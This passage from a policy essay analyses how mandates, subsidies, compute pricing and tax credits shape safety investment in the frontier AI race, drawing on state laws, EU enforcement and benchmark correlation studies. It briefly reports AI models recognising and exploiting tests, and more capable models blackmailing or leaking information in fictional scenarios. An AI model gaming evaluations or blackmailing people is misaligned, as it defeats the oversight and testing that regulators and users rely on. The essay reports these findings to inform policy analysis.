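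Now the law requires 0.30 of the measured part. The firm still wants a total of only 0.10, so it cuts the unmeasured part to zero. Total precaution rises by 0.20, and the welfare loss falls from 64 to 36. If the firm had kept up its unmeasured work, total precaution would have risen by 0.25 and the loss would have fallen to about 30. A requirement of 0.10 or less would not raise total precaution, because the firm would move effort from the unmeasured part to the measured part.

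A regulator could overcome this kind of substitution by requiring more measured precaution. If measured precaution is as effective as unmeasured precaution, requiring 0.90 of it reaches the optimum without any unmeasured precaution.

Unmeasured work is harder to deal with when nothing else can replace it cheaply. Suppose each part has its own specialists and costs 100 times the square of its level. A racing firm again chooses 0.05 of each. Requiring 0.30 of the measured part no longer changes the unmeasured part, so the total rises by the full 0.25. But the best requirement a regulator can set on the measured part is 0.45, which raises the total to only 0.50 and removes half of the welfare loss.

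Inspectors may also misjudge what they do measure. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. A developer could therefore pass a required test without knowing that its model is dangerous.

### Racing faster when the race is safer

In the two-firm example, going slowly is a form of precaution, so a required minimum prevents the firms from speeding up. Gan separates safety from speed in his model of the White House accord. He requires all three firms to devote a higher share of computing power to safety research but lets them choose how much to devote to capability research. The table also shows the results his formulas would give if the firms had kept capability research at 50 per cent.

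| Required safety share | Capability research the firms choose | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk when firms race | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The firms respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the possible reduction. Adding a rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1 per cent.

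Once a quarter of their computing power goes to safety, the firms put the remaining 75 per cent into research and none into serving customers, which used 45 per cent before. This doesn't reduce their payoffs, because Gan leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. Real companies need that income to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less than the firms in the model.

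Gan also tests the case where outside audits instead make safety research more productive. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and firms kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But firms respond by raising their research share to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the productivity increases he tests, up to a doubling, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

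The firms speed up because, once safety research has removed much of the danger, another month of delay reduces risk by less, while arriving early still takes just as many customers from rivals. Firms under a common rule would also use part of the safety gain to go faster. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, they raise their research share from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent, and their risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

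Firms can also respond by slowing down. If safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, firms learn so little by waiting that they race at the 95 per cent limit, with a risk of 89 per cent. Raising productivity from there to his baseline slows them to 50 per cent and lowers the risk by 14 points, compared with 11 points if they had raced at 50 per cent all along. A safety mandate might therefore slow a race in which safety research had been achieving very little. Gan's productivity figure comes from a forecasting group's judgement about how much a regulated slowdown would help, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

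### Thresholds, borders and smaller rivals

Most proposed mandates apply only above a certain size, which gives firms a reason to stay just below it. In the two-firm example, a firm that is exempt from the 0.90 minimum while its rival obeys it would win 66 per cent of the time and earn 35.5. It would choose to stay exempt even if that cut its chance of winning to 35 per cent.

Three US states have passed safety laws for frontier AI (the most advanced models), all with the same thresholds. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The Illinois law counts later fine-tuning towards the training threshold and affiliates' revenue towards the revenue threshold, so a developer gains little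 by splitting up its training or its company. The leading developers could hardly shrink enough to avoid the heaviest duties. However, a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but nothing yet to sell would avoid most of the duties.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the European Union has a lower computing threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Firms could gain by avoiding the thresholds, but that is not evidence that any has held back a training run. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises such companies, tells those near the thresholds to prepare to cross them.

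Firms might also move, or release their systems elsewhere. If only one of the two firms must take a precaution level of 0.90, it would lose 36.5 by staying in the race and 21 by quitting, so it quits. Any minimum above about 0.67 that applies to only one firm makes that firm quit. Disasters still become rarer, as they do when a high fee drives one firm out, but only because the remaining firm no longer has a rival. A country facing several foreign developers could lose its own developers while the foreign ones keep racing.

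Legislators have tried to make relocating pointless by regulating developers wherever their models are used. The Illinois law applies to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly within the state. Gao's *EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement* (2026), an article in Chinese, explains that EU rules cover foreign providers that sell into Europe. To escape these rules, a developer would have to give up its customers in those places, which is a much bigger sacrifice than moving an office.

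This works less well before release, when there are no customers to lose. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

A large firm may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose the 0.90 minimum comes with paperwork that costs one firm 2 and the other 7. The second firm would expect to lose 3.5 by staying and only 3 by leaving, so it leaves. The first firm's payoff rises from 1.5 to 54.5, so it has a strong reason to ask for more paperwork. Society also gains, but only because the example omits what customers lose when competition disappears.

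The state laws are badly suited to this tactic because of their revenue threshold. Illinois also charges its administrative fees only to large developers. Costs could still mount if every state wrote different rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made this objection to two California laws on AI auditing, according to Xinhua. OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports. OpenAI may want its main rivals to face the same rules, or it may just want to avoid fifty different sets of rules. Because the shared thresholds largely spare smaller firms, the endorsement is weak evidence of a plan to exclude them.

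### Lobbying over the standard

The evidence that companies try to weaken the rules themselves is much stronger. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and the ability to shut a model down completely. Its penalties would have reached 10 per cent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 after strong opposition from industry.

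Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July and removed it before the final version. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

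New York's RAISE Act originally required audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after months of negotiation marked by "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Zhang's *New York fires the first shot in AI regulation* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that the big developers lobbied against the bill for a year, then endorsed it a month after the governor signed it. It adds that at a city council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to withhold a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

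The two-firm example would lead us to expect this sequence from firms that want a common rule well below the social optimum, but the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. Newsom said he vetoed the bill in 2024 because it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to where people would use the model. Illinois also passed an audit requirement in July 2026 despite opposition from what the NYU Stern Center calls a fierce lobby, though Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of that lobby.

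CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. In the two-firm example, mirroring current practice means setting a minimum of 0.10, which changes nothing.

### What the law required in late 2026

None of the main laws sets a safety level that a frontier model must reach. The EU comes closest, because its officials can judge a provider's precautions inadequate and order changes.

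| | Duties apply from | Who decides how much precaution is enough | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | The provider at first, but the EU's AI Office can order more | The AI Office may test models; no compulsory independent audit | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | None required | $1 million |
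| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with most major duties from 2028 | The developer | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three state laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, report on new models before deployment, and tell the state about serious incidents. It must also follow its framework, but it decides what the framework promises. California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that developers follow their frameworks, according to Akerman, another law firm. New York has a new office to oversee developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

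Illinois auditors will check whether companies keep their promises, not whether the promises are good enough. This could discourage companies from making ambitious promises. A firm that promised precaution of 0.60 and managed 0.50 would be in breach, while a firm that promised 0.10 and delivered it would pass.

Disclosure can still help indirectly. Illinois developers will have to publish and explain any important change to their frameworks within 30 days. Rivals with a safety agreement would then learn within a month if one of them openly lowered its standards, though not if it did so in secret. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That objection is fair against writing today's tests into law, but weaker against letting an agency set a minimum standard and revise it.

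The EU's powers go further. Since 2 August 2026, its officials have been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

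These powers depend on what officials can find out. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

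The fines also look small beside the gains from racing. In the two-firm example, a fine that is sure to be imposed and is worth 3 per cent of the prize could enforce a minimum of at most about 0.34. If the fine were worth 0.6 per cent, it could enforce only about 0.21. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. This comparison is rough because revenue isn't the prize. The EU's power to block a model is a more serious threat because blocking it would take away part of the prize.

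The United States had no general federal law on private AI systems as of early November, according to Zhang. An executive order from June set up a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine models before release.

California may be the first state to set an actual level of required precaution. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards written by the state, with independent testing during training and before release. Under these recommendations, the state could order a dangerous model shut down. CSIS had described that idea as losing support only months earlier. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would directly limit one source of speed,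 and Gan's results suggest that a safety mandate needs a direct limit of this kind. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

Congress might also overrule the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would set them aside for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft described by Stan would do the same, although it includes a power to block unsafe models that none of the three state laws contains.

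## Subsidies for safety research that also advances capabilities

Companies lobby against rules that cost them money, but few would refuse payment for being careful. In the two-firm example, suppose the government pays each firm 80 per unit of precaution. Precaution rises to the same level as with a charge of 80 on missing precaution, because either way a firm is 0.8 better off for each extra hundredth:

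s = (30 + 80 − 20)/100 = 0.90.

But the charge raises 8 from each firm, while the subsidy costs the public 72 per firm. Each firm's expected payoff is −4.5 with the charge and 75.5 with the subsidy, and the difference of 80 is in effect a payment for taking part in the race.

That payment attracts new firms. A newcomer with no chance of winning could spend 50 on full precaution and collect 80. Society would gain nothing from its work, since somebody else wins the same prize. The charge instead drives one of the two firms out unless the government returns the money, because a firm whose rival chooses 0.90 loses 4.5 by staying in the race and only 3 by leaving.

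Money transferred from taxpayers to the firms isn't lost to society, but taxes discourage work and investment. The subsidy costs 144 in total and removes a welfare loss of 64. If each unit of tax raised did more than about 0.44 units of damage elsewhere in the economy, the subsidy would do more harm than good.

The government can reduce both problems by paying only for precaution above a baseline. With a baseline of 0.50, a firm that chooses 0.90 receives 32, just enough to leave it as well off as if it had ignored the offer and stayed at 0.10. The newcomer with no chance of winning would now receive 40 and spend 50, so it would stay out. If the baseline were any higher, the original firms would ignore the offer and stay at 0.10.

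### When safety work helps a firm win

In the models discussed so far, precaution only slows a firm down. But a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the system easier to sell. The method may also make the system more dangerous, if a more useful system can do more damage.

Let g be the amount by which a unit of safety work raises a firm's chance of winning, and m the disaster risk it adds. A unit of safety work now reduces the firm's chance of winning by k − g instead of k, and its chance of causing a disaster by q − m instead of q. The firm keeps adding safety work until the cost of a little more equals what it gains:

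c·s = (q − m)h − (k − g)V + subsidy.

Society's condition is simpler. Any prize money one firm gains through g comes from its rival, so only the effect on disasters matters:

c·s = (q − m)H.

The right subsidy is the difference between the two:

(q − m)(H − h) + (k − g)V.

The first part pays the firm for protecting others, and the second makes up for the prize money it gives up by being careful. With c, q, h, H, k and V as before, the results are:

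| Gain in chance of winning, g | Added disaster risk, m | Firms choose without a subsidy | Social optimum | Right subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.54 | −14 (a charge) |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | None |

When g is 0.7, firms do too much safety work even without a subsidy. Each hopes to overtake the other, but their efforts cancel out and the added risk remains. If a government thought g was 0.1 and paid the subsidy of 46, both firms would do the maximum amount of safety work, and the welfare loss would rise from 2 to 21.

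If m is greater than q, the work causes more disasters than it prevents, and any subsidy that increases it is harmful. With m at 0.12, a subsidy of 46 would raise safety work from 0 to 0.30 and the expected number of disasters from 0.20 to 0.21, even though the firms could sincerely describe all the work as safety research.

A subsidy is still justified when safety research has a moderate commercial benefit. With m at 0.04, the right subsidy stays above zero until g reaches 0.56, almost three times the prize money that precaution would otherwise cost. The online essay *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* argues that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge. Developers will pay for the research themselves if that edge is very large, but if it is small they will still do too little, because they don't count the harm to outsiders.

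### Cheaper computing power

A government that can't measure safety work might instead subsidize an input to that work, such as computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Using more computing power for safety therefore leaves less for performance. Researchers call this lost performance the "safety tax", though it is not a government tax.

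Safety rises with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, and performance does so at a rate β. But better performance makes a system harder to keep safe, at a rate θ. If a developer doubles the computing power it spends on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 per cent when θ is 2.

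For identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. When performance grows faster than safety, a general subsidy mostly speeds up the race. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. That is weak evidence about θ, because it doesn't show how hard it will be to make much more powerful systems safe.

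The government could instead subsidize one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, nobody else can compete, and that developer can spend freely on safety, as a well-funded public developer might. In the model, the risk of disaster then falls towards zero. A small subsidy can raise the risk, because it may only make the race closer.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the leader gets twice as much performance as the laggard from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves one developer's price. When θ is moderately high, the safest policy is to subsidize only the leader. Subsidizing the laggard backfires because it closes the gap, which gives both developers more reason to cut safety. When θ is higher still, subsidizing nobody is safest, though subsidizing the leader is still safer than subsidizing the laggard.

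The advice can reverse when θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and a bigger lead mainly tempts the one behind to cut corners. A government would have to know which case applies before choosing whom to help.

Subsidizing the developer that worries more about disaster improves safety in the model if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve. If their views differ only somewhat, the subsidy often reduces safety, because the less worried rival takes more risks to catch up. When the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. That developer then has less need to take risks, and its more cautious rival gives up less safety to keep pace.

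These results come from solving the model by computer for many parameter values, not from a proof. Jensen and colleagues also fix the number of developers, so the model leaves out newcomers that a subsidy might attract. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount would reward precaution directly, as the subsidy in the two-firm example does, but someone would have to carry out the audit.

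### Subsidies where safety sells

Safety is most likely to be profitable where customers notice failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that lose money when their chatbots give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider can make the model safer for every agency, and each agency can pay for further training of its own.

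Competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot takes business from rivals. This is like the case where g is 0.7. If at least three agencies sell close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), they also invest more than would be best for firms and customers together, when direct harm to customers from accidents isn't counted. The provider may invest too little, because the agencies pay it only part of what its work is worth to them.

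The effect of a subsidy depends on which firm receives it. While the agencies still do their own safety training, they cut it back whenever the provider does more, so a modest subsidy to the provider shifts the work between firms without changing how safe the chatbots are. A subsidy to the agencies increases total safety training. In one version of Tsoy's formula (β = 1), halving their costs raises it by 41 per cent. Once the provider does so much safety training that the agencies do none, only a subsidy to the provider helps.

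Tsoy compares subsidies with audits and fines, all of which can increase safety investment. Audits and fines reduce profits, so they may slow the adoption of AI, and a very strict audit could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both profits and safety but require public money. The government might recover some of it by taxing the companies, which as a group can gain when the provider invests more. Merely moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider passes the cost back through its fees.

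The comparison favors audits because Tsoy assumes that inspectors enforce them perfectly. It also favors subsidies because the model covers everyday errors, such as bad travel advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A provider's exit is a clear loss if everyday errors are the worst it can cause, but if its next model might cause a disaster, slower adoption could be a reason to prefer audits.

### How far safety and capabilities overlap

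To set a subsidy, a government would need to estimate g and m for real safety research. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared it with scores on safety benchmarks across up to 26 chat models. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Some of the correlations were:

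| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
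| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A high correlation shows that more capable models get better safety scores, but it doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable. The correlation creates a different problem for a subsidy. If the government paid for higher scores on TruthfulQA, a developer could earn the money by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present progress in capability as progress in safety, and they warn that researchers may do the same to win grants.

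A benchmark's scoring formula can matter as much as its subject. Researchers use two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. RMS calibration error measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy is 0.20. A subsidy for calibration would therefore reward quite different work depending on which formula the government chose.

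Newer studies have found similar problems in tests of AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models classify records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with their balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but at only 0.16 with their ability to recognize harmless records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

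Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and was the worst at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more capable models tended to blackmail people or leak information more often (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety).

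These samples are small. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks, but it disappeared with 18 models.

Certifiers couldn't avoid these problems by choosing tests labeled as safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a popular measure of bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

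Some evidence is more favorable to the idea that money can buy safety separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review of research on AI agents, finds that gains in the two are only partly correlated. It also reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. A subsidy that reached this kind of work could therefore pay for improvements that wouldn't happen otherwise.

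None of these studies measures m, the danger that safety work adds by making a system more powerful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that test scores can miss it, because a model can pass more safety tests than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. For example, GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but it might help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

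### A US tax credit for safety research

The most detailed subsidy proposal in the United States came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in March 2025. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what they spend on qualifying research. To receive it, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with exceptions for security) and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

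The group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) that financial incentives had a better chance than new rules, for which there was "virtually no appetite among Republicans". The law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in their law review article *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They think tax incentives could correct this without making capability research unprofitable, and so without giving up the race with China.

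The rate looks low for the size of the problem. In the original two-firm example, a credit for 25 per cent of a firm's precaution costs would raise precaution only from 0.10 to 0.13 and reduce the welfare loss from 64 to 59. Reaching 0.90 would take a credit of 89 per cent, because a tax credit can't refund the prize money a firm loses by going slowly. The larger credit would cost 36 per firm, half as much as the subsidy of 80 per unit, because the government would pay a share of actual costs instead of a flat rate.

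The credit could be weaker still, depending on how it is calculated. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. In the example, 25 per cent of that spending, or $10 million, is treated as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the developer would save $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of what it spent. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

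The example also applies the 25 per cent to all of the spending, not just the increase over the previous year. On that reading, a developer that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million would earn the whole benefit for $1 million of new research. Paying only for the increase would be closer to the baseline in the two-firm example. Developers that make losses would get nothing unless the credit were refundable or they could sell it, and Haykel mentions both options.

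A safety credit would also have to compete with the existing general US research credit, which is open to research on capabilities too. OpenAI has asked for changes to the general credit's rules. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports counting computing capacity that a company reserves in another firm's data centre towards that credit. If this also made training powerful models cheaper, it would offset some of the advantage that a safety credit was meant to create.

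### What counts as safety, and who decides

Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including alignment, protection against attacks, privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI. The list is broad enough to cover much of ordinary product development. For example, research on how people work best with AI could produce a safer system or just a more popular one. The credit would pay the same rate for work with very different values of g and m in the two-firm example.

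The publication rule would help outsiders check what the money had bought. It would also weaken the firm's own incentive to do the work, since its rival could use the findings too. When g is 0.1 and m is 0.04, losing that private gain would raise the right subsidy from 46 to 56. The rule may still be worthwhile, because published safety methods could make the rival's systems safer too.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions but wouldn't have to. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an early draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI. The draft suggested starting with broad categories of spending that inspectors can verify, such as staff training and testing systems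 against attacks, and refining the categories later.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed where they spent it. He thinks AI companies need the same incentive. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, but gave it only 1 or 2 per cent. The comparison is weaker for checking results, because regulators can decide whether a drug treats a rare disease, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether research has made advanced AI safer.

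Arbel accepts that the most serious objection is the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense. This answers only part of the objection, because a company could instead relabel research it was going to do anyway. Relabeling takes little more than paperwork, and the public would pay for the research without getting any extra safety.

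Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The threat would discourage some carelessness, but no more than liability capped at the value of the credit would.

Another part of their plan would give the credit to customers who buy certified AI services. Arbel suggests 10 per cent as an example. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would then have a reason to seek certification. In the two-firm example, this would raise g, since a certified firm would win more business. But it would also make the whole market more valuable and so increase the prize for winning it. Arbel admits that comprehensive certification criteria may not exist yet, and the studies of benchmarks suggest that developers could meet many of the available criteria just by building more capable models.

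A narrower tax credit would be easier to defend. It could cover outside audits, protection against model theft, and tests for dangerous abilities. These probably do less to help a company win than research on making models more useful. The IRS could also check an auditor's invoice without deciding whether a new training method is really about safety.
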